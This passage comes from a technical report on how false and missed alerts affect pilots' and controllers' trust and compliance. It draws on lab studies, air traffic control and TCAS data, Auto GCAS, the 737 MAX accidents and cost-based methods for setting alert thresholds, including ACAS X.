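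The choice of studies also limits how well the rule applies to pilots. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people could see all the information the aid used, so a participant who ignored the aid could still do the task. A pilot approaching a runway in clear daylight is in roughly the same position. In fog, the pilot may see nothing until the last few seconds, so even a mediocre detector could be much better than none if its sensor works in fog.

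Two aids with the same reliability can have different effects. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, participants whose 60% reliable aid gave false alerts were clearly worse at detecting faults than participants with no aid. Those whose 60% reliable aid missed faults did not differ significantly from the no-aid group in accuracy or speed.

Overall reliability is even less informative when danger is rare. Half of the trials in that experiment contained a fault, but the next table shows the same two aids at the runway, with an assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000 approaches.

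| Aid | Overall reliability in the experiment | Overall reliability on the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger but alerts on 80% of safe cases | 60% | 20% |
| Never gives a false alert but misses 80% of dangers | 60% | 99.9992% |

Safe cases largely determine the overall score, as they do a supplier's accuracy figure. The second aid would easily pass a 70% test even though it would fail to warn pilots of four out of five occupied runways.

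Measured reliability also depends on which safe cases analysts count. Rein and colleagues found this with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead for air traffic controllers. When they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which the software had correctly given no alert, its reliability was above their confidence interval. When they counted no correct non-alerts, its reliability was below the interval. A buyer using the 70% rule could have accepted or rejected the same software depending on how the analysts had counted.

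Pilots may keep using a system that makes their performance worse. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### How people judge the mistakes of AI detectors

Most of these experiments used simple aids whose errors had no visible pattern. People can compare a camera-based detector's errors with what they see, which affects how they judge the detector.

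*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) asked people to judge an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Müller placed the highlights by hand, so the errors were fully controlled. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants each saw 48 sequences of ten images and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when detection was perfect, 66 when the AI missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain view.

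The position of the missed person affected the rating most. Among people who were hard to see, missing one on the track close to the train lowered the rating to 36, while missing one far away and clear of the track left it at 82. Müller had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger, but they still marked it down for failing to recognise who was at risk.

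Pilots would probably judge the runway function in a similar way. A pilot who heard about a missed van at the far end of the runway and a missed airliner at the touchdown point would consider the airliner the worse error, though an engineer might record the two as equal. The people who approve such systems can be influenced in the same way. An evaluator who watches recordings may score how serious the situation was instead of how well the detector performed, unless the scoring rules separate the two.

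These participants were not pilots or train drivers, and they rated the AI without having to act on its output. Ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour. Müller cites work by Huegli and colleagues (2025) in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust. Müller also reports an earlier fault-detection study in which the AI sometimes missed a fault while highlighting an unaffected area. This combined error impaired performance more than the two errors did separately, possibly because the false highlight drew attention away from the real fault. Similarly, if the runway function's display marked a shadow but not a van beyond it, the pilot might miss the van.

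### What carries over to the cockpit

False alerts make people slower to respond and more inclined to check, and this is the finding most likely to hold for airline pilots. It appears in many laboratory tasks, and the F-16 pilots behaved the same way under simulated attack. The size of the delay is much less certain. False alerts added 1.3 seconds in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, in which time an airliner at a typical approach speed of 140 knots travels about 90 metres. But those participants had to read an awkward gauge, and a pilot might need only a glance outside, which could make the delay shorter.

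The runway function's alerts would also be right less often than any that researchers have tested. About 1% of them would be right, compared with 10% for the least trustworthy alarms in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. If the laboratory trend continued down to 1%, pilots would almost never comply without checking the alert first. But they may comply more often than that, because a needless go-around is minor compared with a collision and because they have procedures and training that the students in the experiments lacked. Air traffic controllers' responses to real conflict alerts, and pilots' departures from collision-avoidance commands, provide a better test of whether these differences keep people complying.

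Meyer's prediction about missed alerts is even harder to apply. People reduce their reliance after they notice misses, and participants in these experiments experienced them repeatedly. At the assumed base rate, a pilot would have only a 1 in 12 chance of experiencing a miss in her career, even if the runway function had a sensitivity of 50%. Most pilots might therefore gradually check the runway less. Showing pilots the system's confidence might guide them better, but the intermediate alert level in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments had no general benefit.

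The following predictions combine the experimental results with these limits.

| Error pattern | Expected behaviour | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent false positives | Slower responses and more checking; some people ignore alerts, especially when busy or unable to check | Strong for the direction, from many laboratory studies and one with F-16 pilots; weak for the size of the effect in airline flying |
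| Frequent false positives with few misses | Possibly extra monitoring during silence, at the expense of flying | Contested: Dixon and colleagues found it, but Wickens and Colcombe's pilots flew better |
| Misses that pilots notice | Prompt responses to alerts, but closer monitoring between them and less attention to other tasks | Moderate: good laboratory support, mostly from people who were not airline pilots |
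| Misses too rare for pilots to notice | Growing reliance, whatever the true sensitivity | Weak: an inference from the model and the low base rate |
| Errors that a person would find obvious | Greater loss of trust than after understandable errors | Moderate for ratings, weak for behaviour |
| Rare alerts, about 1% of them right, for a severe danger | Compliance at first, with an uncertain decline after repeated false positives | Very weak: outside the range tested |

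## Checking the prediction against flight operations

Laboratory studies predict that when many alerts are wrong, people will respond to them more slowly or stop responding. The strongest evidence that this need not happen to trained professionals comes from air traffic control. En route controllers, who handle aircraft cruising between airports, watch traffic on radar screens. Software also tracks the aircraft and raises a conflict alert when two seem about to pass closer than the rules allow.

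### Controllers and conflict alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar data surrounding 495 conflict alerts. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path and how long the change took. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. A conference paper on the same work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports five facilities and slightly different totals.

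If false alerts lead controllers to neglect real ones, controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts should have missed more real conflicts or reacted to them later. These controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real, and they responded no more slowly than other controllers. Leaving a false alert unanswered is usually right. In many cases, controllers had changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

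The comparison is limited because five facilities provide only five false-positive rates, so a modest effect could have been missed. More than half of this system's alerts were also right, compared with an assumed 1 in 102 for the runway function, which makes it a much more trustworthy system.

An FAA study found the same habit of acting early. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 5 en route facilities and 17 facilities that handle traffic at or near airports. FAA managers requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Controllers took no action on 62% of the en route alerts and 44% of the others, yet none of these cases involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft far enough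 apart. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, about twice the share that Wickens and colleagues found. Much of the gap probably comes from how "unnecessary" was defined. Adding the alerts that drew no response to those that came after the controller had acted gives almost exactly 81% for airport facilities and 87% for en route ones. By this definition, an alert about a real conflict is unnecessary if the controller is already dealing with it. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) put the unnecessary share of en route conflict alerts at 62%, the same share that drew no response in the earlier report.

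Counting an alert as unnecessary because nobody responded to it is risky, since the count would include any real alerts that controllers ignored. The absence of operational errors makes this less worrying here. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert software, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because the interruptions add to workload and might desensitise controllers over time.

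Controllers can act before a conflict alert because looking for conflicts is their job. Their radar screen shows the aircraft that the software is tracking, so an alert often concerns a pair they have already considered. A pilot at 300 feet has many tasks besides searching the runway for vehicles, and in haze may be unable to see it at all. Controllers also get enough alerts to learn which kinds are usually wrong, while a pilot would get about 16 false positives from the runway function in a whole career.

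Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less, which suggests how much their own view of the traffic matters. The runway function would be most useful in similar circumstances, when the crew cannot see the danger for themselves.

Later work in West Africa covers a system whose alerts were almost never right. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, collected all 315 short-term conflict alerts from one region's upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three controllers reviewed them and found only two valid. That is 0.6%, a little lower than the runway function's assumed predictive value. (The paper gives the false share as 99.99%, but 313 out of 315 is 99.4%.)

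A few recurring causes produced nearly all the errors. In 229 cases, a single aircraft's radar position did not match the position it broadcast, so the software treated it as two aircraft in almost the same place. Another 29 alerts came from misplaced tracks where there was no aircraft. Some of the rest occurred when controllers closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, which they knew could set off an alert.

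Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Seven said that they usually inhibited the false alerts because there were so many, and 19 said that they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. Nineteen reported a higher workload, and ten reported poorer awareness of the traffic. These are controllers' own accounts, and with only two valid alerts in 11 months, nobody could measure whether controllers responded more slowly to real ones. No incident occurred. Even so, seven controllers described the habit that the laboratory work predicts, and they had formed it in a system that produced about one alert a day across the whole airspace.

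Errors with a recognisable pattern may be easier to tolerate, because staff can learn to spot them. But staff may also be more likely to dismiss any alert that fits the pattern without checking it. Pilots who knew that a hangar's shadow set off the runway function at sunset might blame the shadow again when an aircraft was standing there.

### How pilots fly TCAS advisories

A conflict alert prompts a controller to look into a situation, whereas a TCAS resolution advisory gives pilots instructions on how to fly, which their procedures require them to follow. Pilots should therefore be likely to comply.

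Eurocontrol, which supports air traffic management across Europe, checked this with radar data. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) analysed a year of recordings from the busy core of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It found 1,373 resolution advisories, or one every 6,600 hours or so. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years.

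The researchers compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed TCAS required, using only advisories that lasted longer than eight seconds. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots will start to respond within five seconds. The researchers counted an advisory as followed if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Otherwise, they classed the response as too weak, excessive or opposite, meaning the aircraft was moving the wrong way. By this measure, pilots followed only 38% of first advisories, while 24% of responses were too weak, 4% were excessive and 34% were opposite.

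The 34% figure probably overstates how many crews climbed when told to descend, or the reverse, because radar times manoeuvres imprecisely. The antenna takes time to turn, so an advisory can reach the ground system up to three seconds late, and the air traffic control software estimates vertical speed instead of reading it from the aircraft's instruments. An aircraft that is climbing fast when its crew is told to descend also keeps climbing briefly before it can start down.

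A 2021 update, summarised in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, applied a second set of criteria that made more allowance for large changes in vertical speed.

| Response | Original criteria | More lenient criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, at 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed, at 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite, at 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite, at 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

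Nearly all of the opposite responses disappeared under the second method, so anyone quoting the original figure should include this correction. Under both methods, however, crews were not flying about 45% of advisories at the required rate after 12 seconds. That group includes pilots who responded too weakly or too strongly, as well as any who did nothing. Onboard recordings could show which method is more accurate, but airlines typically do not share the results of their own checks.

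It is also unclear how much harm the poor responses did. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020), a presentation given while the report was under review, stated that vertical separation fell significantly when pilots did not respond correctly. The later article by Drozdowski and Michalski is more cautious. They found cases of reduced separation, but too few for a statistical conclusion. They were most concerned about advisories that TCAS later strengthened or reversed because the first instruction was not providing enough separation. Crews flew about half of these incorrectly, but there were only about 30.

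The radar study cannot show whether earlier false positives made pilots less willing to comply, because it did not look into reasons. Two-thirds of all the advisories were to level off. TCAS often issues these when two aircraft are climbing and descending quickly towards levels 1,000 feet apart, as their controllers intend, and would have been safe anyway. Under the original criteria, pilots followed 40% of level-off advisories, compared with 20% to 25% of those to climb or descend. This may be a sign that needless advisories did not reduce compliance, since pilots might otherwise be expected to follow level-off advisories least. But levelling off usually requires a smaller change, so more aircraft would complete it in eight seconds even if pilots trusted both kinds equally.

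### Why pilots depart from a command

In a simulator, researchers can see what a pilot did instead of following an instruction. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) tested 18 airline pilots, who had an average of 15,200 flying hours and had each received about seven resolution advisories in service. They flew instrument approaches beside another aircraft landing on a parallel runway 4,300 feet away. On every approach, the other aircraft strayed towards them. On two-thirds of the approaches, a modified TCAS issued commands to climb or descend, and on the rest the pilots had only a traffic display.

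Pilots conformed if they began the manoeuvre within five seconds and flew it at least as firmly as TCAS assumes. They did not conform on about 40% of the approaches with commands. When no command appeared, their manoeuvres differed from what TCAS would have chosen more than 75% of the time, so the commands influenced them. Near misses, in which the aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other, were least common when pilots saw a command and followed it. The difference was statistically significant only when compared with approaches where pilots saw no command and chose a different manoeuvre from the one TCAS would have chosen.

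Slow reactions explain only part of the non-conformance. Two-thirds of the pilots' responses began within five seconds, but only 61% of those matched the command. Surprise is harder to judge from this experiment, because the pilots soon learned that the other aircraft would always stray. It is a more plausible explanation in airline service, where years pass between advisories. The Eurocontrol data are ambiguous about surprise. Under the original criteria, many more advisories counted as followed at 12 seconds than at 8, which would fit crews being startled and then recovering. But there was no improvement under the more lenient criteria.

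The simulator evidence fits better with pilots forming their own view of the traffic. Those who did not follow the vertical command turned more often, as if they thought turning away had solved the problem. Pilots also complied less with commands when they had more detailed traffic displays, which they strongly preferred. Seventeen of the 18 pilots liked seeing the other aircraft's approach path. That feature encouraged them to judge danger by how far the aircraft had strayed sideways, whereas TCAS also uses how fast the two aircraft are closing.

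A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (1997), Pritchett and Hansman asked 12 people, none of them airline pilots, to indicate when an aircraft on a parallel approach was becoming a threat. The display could show the boundary of a simple danger zone, the boundary used by a more sophisticated alert, or neither. When there were no automatic alerts, people who could see a boundary reacted closer to the moment when an alert based on it would have triggered.

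Pilots sometimes have good reasons to disagree with an alert. Pritchett and Hansman cite a 1993 survey in which pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7% of TCAS commands. Some said they had the other aircraft in sight or knew from the radio what its crew intended, information that TCAS may lack. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and departing from the command can undo a plan in which one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

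Distrust is harder to establish. Pritchett and Hansman reasonably argue that pilots check commands partly because past false alarms have lowered their confidence, but their experiments did not vary how many false alarms the pilots had experienced. The airline pilots also preferred, by a factor of four, having the TCAS alerts and commands to flying without them. They evidently valued the system and still overrode it, so asking whether they trusted it would not have predicted what they did.

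As for poor training, the experimenters deliberately gave no advice on which avoidance manoeuvre was best, so the pilots' choices may be a poor guide to what a well-rehearsed crew would do. The Eurocontrol study found no significant differences between crews of aircraft registered in EASA countries and other crews, and little difference between aircraft types. Poor training in only certain countries or fleets is therefore an unlikely explanation, though training could be inadequate everywhere.

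These studies suggest that pilots often judge a situation for themselves, even when the system's designers expect them to obey, and that their judgement depends on what else they can see and hear. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that pilots ignore alerts they distrust. After a correct alert on a clear evening, a crew may look at the runway, see nothing and continue the landing, even if they have never had a false alert.

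### Automatic recovery in fighters

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the wings level and pulls up by itself, so it does not depend on pilots complying with alerts. Its designers still had to persuade pilots to leave it switched on.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists the developers' main requirements for the collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unexpected 5g pull-up could spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft. Pilots might also turn the system off after a single false fly-up (an automatic recovery when no collision was imminent), as one of them had warned. It would then prevent no collisions, so it was worth giving up some protection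 to keep false fly-ups very rare.

Because of these priorities, the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. For the same reasons, pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off altogether. Each of these design choices allows some crashes that the system could otherwise have prevented.

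To decide when an automatic recovery would count as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The developers measured timing as the seconds left until the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. From these results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system waited until less than that remained, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the recovery would not be a nuisance.

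An automatic system can wait this long because it doesn't have to warn anyone or persuade them to act. TCAS has to allow five seconds for the pilot to react before the aircraft begins to manoeuvre. A runway alert would also have to come early enough for the crew to respond. At that point the aircraft ahead might still turn off in time, so leaving the decision to the crew causes some of the false positives.

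Auto GCAS worked as intended in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. No alert could have helped him while he was unconscious, but Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

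Field studies of trust cited by Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons why pilots accepted the system. They had learned the recovery in training, so it made sense to them when it happened. The off switch also helped and, at least among test pilots, so did knowing that the system was 98% reliable. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a failure.

Hobbs and Li put the number of pilots saved by the system at 13, which is better evidence of its value than any trust score. This record does not confirm the prediction that one false fly-up would make pilots switch the system off. Testing that would require records of false fly-ups and of how often the pilots who experienced them later flew with the system off. The prediction was one pilot's opinion about a system that takes over the controls, and pilots might be more forgiving of a voice they can overrule.

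### When the alert is missing or does not help

The Auto GCAS developers accepted some missed dangers in return for fewer false positives. Missing alerts can contribute to accidents. In 17 of the 54 cases in Mumaw's accident review, no alert sounded for the hazard, and the pattern varied greatly by hazard.

Low airspeed accounted for 11 cases. In seven there was no alert for it, in one the alert malfunctioned, and in three the crew did not notice a warning that was only visual. Mumaw traces this to designers' assumption that pilots would watch their speed and notice it falling. Nine of the 11 aircraft went on to approach a stall.

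In all 13 stall cases, the stick shaker made the pilots aware of the danger, but in nine of them the pilot flying responded quite differently from how he should have. Poor training may explain some of these responses. In two cases, the pilots had never been trained to respond to a stall warning.

In four of 12 cases, the terrain warning equipment gave no alert as the aircraft approached the ground. In five others, the crew kept flying towards the terrain while the warning was sounding. Mumaw suggests that these crews were concentrating so hard on something else that they did not take in the warning. In the remaining three, the crew seemed aware of the warning but did too little in response.

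The review cannot rule out that earlier false positives taught some of these crews to discount warnings, because a pilot who heard a warning and dismissed it might look the same in an accident report as one who never took it in. In two accidents involving fast or high approaches, the reviewer allows that the crews may have consciously ignored continuous alerts because they thought they were managing the situation. If so, they disagreed with the alerting system's assessment of the danger, much as pilots did in Pritchett and Hansman's simulator.

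The review gives more direct support to two other concerns, that the system may miss a danger and that the crew may not know what to do when it detects one. A manufacturer that reduced the runway function's false positives by letting it miss more occupied runways would worsen the first problem. Accident data alone can't show whether fewer false positives would justify the extra misses, since they cover only flights that went wrong.

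### False stall warnings on the 737 MAX

A false alert can do harm later by making a pilot doubt a real one. It can also make an emergency worse while it is happening, as it did in two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people in all.

On both flights, one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air read far too high. The captain's stick shaker started at around take-off and kept warning of a stall that was not happening. The same readings went to the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that repeatedly adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, the bad sensor also made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings differ, which triggered more alerts.

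Pilots learn to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but these crews needed to keep the nose up and stop the automatic movements of the tail. The stick shaker therefore warned of the wrong danger, with continuous noise and vibration, while the pilots were trying to work out which instruments to believe. Distrusting the stall warning would have helped, provided they had other evidence to justify it.

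The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS in 2019. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail when it shouldn't, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this, or the other alerts that failure would trigger. The pilots in those tests therefore faced a much simpler problem than the accident crews did.

MCAS pushed the nose down in both crashes, so the stick shaker was not the main cause of either. The Lion Air aircraft had flown the evening before with the same false stall warning. That crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and continued to their destination with the stick shaker still running. A crew could therefore survive the false warning, but we can't tell from the accidents how much harder it made the task for the crews that crashed.

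The runway function could create a smaller version of this problem. If a damaged camera made it report an aircraft that was not there, the crew would go around and then hear the same alert on their next approach, with less fuel. A count of false positives per approach would include two errors, but the crew would be dealing with one recurring fault and would have to decide whether to land despite the warning or divert to another airport.

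## Setting the alert threshold

The developers of the F-16's collision avoidance system accepted some missed dangers to keep false recoveries rare. The designers of the runway function face a similar choice when they set its alert threshold, because raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed alerts.

### Overlapping evidence

Signal detection theory explains why no threshold can eliminate both false alerts and missed hazards. The software mostly gives low scores to clear runways and high scores to occupied ones, but the scores vary enough to overlap. A patch of wet tarmac may score higher than a grey van in haze. In that case, any threshold low enough to catch the van will also produce an alert for the tarmac.

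A common simplification treats both sets of scores as bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres then measures how well the detector separates occupied runways from clear ones, wherever the threshold lies. The centres must be about 5.4 standard deviations apart to give the assumed 99% sensitivity and 0.1% false positive rate. The next table keeps that distance and the earlier assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000, and changes only the threshold.

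| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Alerts that are right | False alerts in a 16,000-approach career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | About 1 in 1,000 | 160 |
| 0.1% (original example) | 99% | 1 in 102 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 95.5% | About 1 in 11 | 1.6 |
| 0.001% | 87.5% | Nearly half | 0.16 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, recommended ROC curves for medical imaging because a single accuracy figure, or one pair of sensitivity and specificity figures, describes a detector poorly. A detector that guesses at random has a curve along the diagonal, and a better detector has a curve closer to the top left corner.

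For the runway function, only the far left edge of the plot matters. Suppliers sometimes quote the area under the whole curve, but most of that area covers false positive rates that no airline would tolerate.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, where the rare false positives occur. If a hangar's shadow scores as high as a real aircraft, raising the threshold will suppress many correct alerts before it suppresses the false alert from the shadow. Designers therefore have to measure the curve, and the table above only illustrates its general shape.

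### Alerting in time

An ROC curve treats each approach as a single judgement, but the evidence usually improves as the aircraft gets closer. At 140 knots on a normal descent path, each second of waiting brings the camera about 72 metres nearer the runway and uses about 12 feet of height that the crew may need for a go-around.

Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, proposed the System Operating Characteristic curve, which uses models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the human response to show the trade-off between unnecessary alerts and collisions. To calculate such a curve, a designer can simulate each encounter twice from the moment of the alert, once with no response to see whether the alert was necessary, and once with a delayed response to see whether it came early enough.

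The system's measured performance includes the pilot's response. If pilots take five seconds to react instead of two, the camera's ROC curve stays the same but the operating curve gets worse.

Carpenter and Kuchar (1997), in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, used similar simulations to set a threshold for aircraft landing side by side. Their system alerted when the chance of a collision during an escape manoeuvre reached a set limit. They aimed for one accident per 1,000 alerts caused by an aircraft straying towards its neighbour, but the rate in tests was about 1 in 250. They identified the scenarios responsible and expected to correct them. A threshold derived from a probability still needs testing because the model behind it is simplified.

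Carpenter and Kuchar's logic delayed an alert for as long as an escape remained safe. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) describes it as alerting once the chance of a collision during the escape reached 1 in 1,000. On the same principle, the runway function would not alert at 1,000 feet even if an aircraft were on the runway, because the crew could still go around safely later. Many aircraft on the runway at that point would leave it in time, so waiting would prevent many false positives.

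Waiting could also damage trust. A crew at 1,000 feet who can see an aircraft on the runway may think the silent function has failed. Winder and Kuchar call an alert or a silence "perceived incorrect" when the operator believes it was the wrong decision, and they count these separately from false alarms. More precise thresholds can make this problem worse. Pritchett and Hansman found that a probability-based threshold avoided both false and late alerts better than a fixed zone between the runways. But the probability-based boundary changed shape with the other aircraft's heading, speed and bank, which made it harder to explain to pilots.

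### Weighing the two errors

To choose a point on the curve, designers need to compare the harm done by each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the runway is occupied, given all the evidence. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a missed alert. The expected cost of alerting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of staying silent is *p* × C_miss. Alerting is the better choice when silence would cost more:

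*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Rearranging gives the cost rule:

**Alert when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss)**

C_miss is an average. It includes missed alerts that do no harm because the crew see the vehicle themselves.

If a missed alert is 10,000 times as bad as a needless go-around, the system should alert when the chance that the runway is occupied exceeds 1 in 10,001. Alerts that barely pass this threshold will be wrong about 9,999 times in 10,000. Alerts based on stronger evidence will be right more often, but nearly all alerts will still be false.

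In the bell-curve example, if a needless go-around carries a penalty of 1 unit and a missed alert 10,000, the four settings in the table total about 1,010, 200, 460 and 1,250 units per 100,000 approaches, from top to bottom. On these assumptions, the original setting has the lowest penalty of the four, even though 101 of its 102 alerts are false, and the best possible setting is only slightly stricter.

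This result depends heavily on how much worse a missed alert is than a false one, which nobody can measure precisely. If a missed alert were only 1,000 times as bad, the best false positive rate would fall to about 0.02%, roughly a fifth of its previous level.

The rule also sets the alert threshold as a probability that the runway is occupied, not as a camera score. At the assumed base rate, the evidence has to be about ten times as likely from an occupied runway as from a clear one to justify an alert. At an airport where occupied runways are ten times rarer, it has to be about 100 times as likely, so the same score threshold can't be the best choice for both airports.

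### When false positives lower compliance

The cost rule treats each alert separately. If a false positive makes a pilot less likely to act on a correct alert years later, its harm goes beyond one go-around. Wickens and Colcombe expected reliance and compliance to move in opposite directions as designers change the threshold.

The next comparison uses two settings close to the middle rows of the earlier table. The compliance figures are invented.

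| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 95% |
| Compliance with correct alerts | 60% | 90% |
| Occupied runways for which the system alerts and the crew act | 59% | 86% |

The last row is sensitivity multiplied by compliance. The higher threshold misses four more occupied runways in every 100, but protects far more crews because more of them act on the alert. If compliance were 90% at both settings, the lower threshold would be better, protecting 89% of crews compared with 86%. The two settings protect the same share of crews if compliance at the lower threshold is about 86%.

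Designers could also count lost compliance as part of the harm of a false positive. Suppose each false positive permanently lowers a pilot's compliance by one percentage point, a drop too small for most experiments to detect, and she has 8,000 approaches left to fly. She can expect to meet 0.08 occupied runways, so the false positive causes about 0.0008 extra failures to act. At 10,000 units of harm per failure, this adds about 8 units to the false positive's original 1. The best alert threshold would then rise ninefold, from 1 chance in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

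To justify figures such as 60% and 90%, researchers would need to observe how airline pilots respond to an unexpected correct alert after experiencing each false positive rate. About 30 pilots at each setting would usually be enough to detect a gap that large, but detecting a gap of four percentage points would require more than 1,000. The researchers would also have to count responses to correct alerts separately, because a pilot who lands after looking out and seeing a clear runway has not complied with the alert but has not made the flight less safe.

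Laboratory studies don't show how far compliance would fall among airline pilots. If it didn't fall, the designers would have no reason to accept extra missed alerts to preserve it. They could return to the simple cost rule, with the workload and risk of a needless go-around included in C_FP.

### ACAS X

The runway function only has to decide whether to alert, but a collision avoidance system also has to choose a manoeuvre, and it makes both decisions again every second. TCAS does this with many hand-written rules. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory specified the possible outcomes and how bad each would be, then used a computer to calculate the best action in each situation.

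*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a model of aircraft motion that gives the probability of each position the aircraft might reach one second later. The system assigns a large penalty to a near collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to an alert. Strengthening or reversing the alert adds a further penalty.

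The computer begins at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each situation one second earlier, it calculates the average penalty for commanding a climb, commanding a descent or giving no alert. It stores the action with the lowest penalty, along with that penalty, then uses the stored penalties to repeat the calculation for two seconds earlier, and so on. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft every second and looks up the best action in the table.

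In an earlier research version of the system, described in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer set the cost of a near collision at 1 and that of a first alert at 0.01. After 19 seconds of one simulated encounter, the expected costs were 0.044 for a command to descend, 0.046 for no alert and 0.055 for a command to climb, so the system commanded a descent.

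The figure for no alert includes the possibility of alerting a second later, whereas the simple cost rule compares alerting now with never alerting. In *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, Winder and Kuchar had already identified accounting for later decisions as an advantage of the method.

It also explains why ACAS X may delay an alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, a feature that surprised many engineers who knew TCAS. An immediate command might be unnecessary or send the aircraft the wrong way, so the system may wait until it is clearer which aircraft will pass above the other.

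In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. (They also mention a 54% safety improvement, but by their risk figures, 54% is roughly the share of TCAS's risk that remained.) Changing the threshold alone would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. ACAS X reduced both, so it has a better operating curve.

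However, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on parallel approaches, which the designers had not included in the motion model. They later developed a separate table for these approaches.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers adjusted the system's penalties over nine versions in fifteen months. The first version reversed its commands nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one simulated encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made it infinite for any further one. They also raised the penalty for commands that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing, because pilots find these more disruptive.

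The final version had 59% less collision risk than TCAS and gave 28% fewer disruptive commands. It also gave fewer alerts overall, by 59% according to the abstract and summary table but 50% according to the main text. The developers ran the simulations behind these results themselves, although they tested the alert rates on more than 100,000 recorded encounters.

The costs in ACAS X are therefore settings that engineers adjusted until the simulated system behaved acceptably, not measures of harm in money or lives. The makers of the runway function could do the same, but they would need to state what they considered acceptable and how they had tested it.

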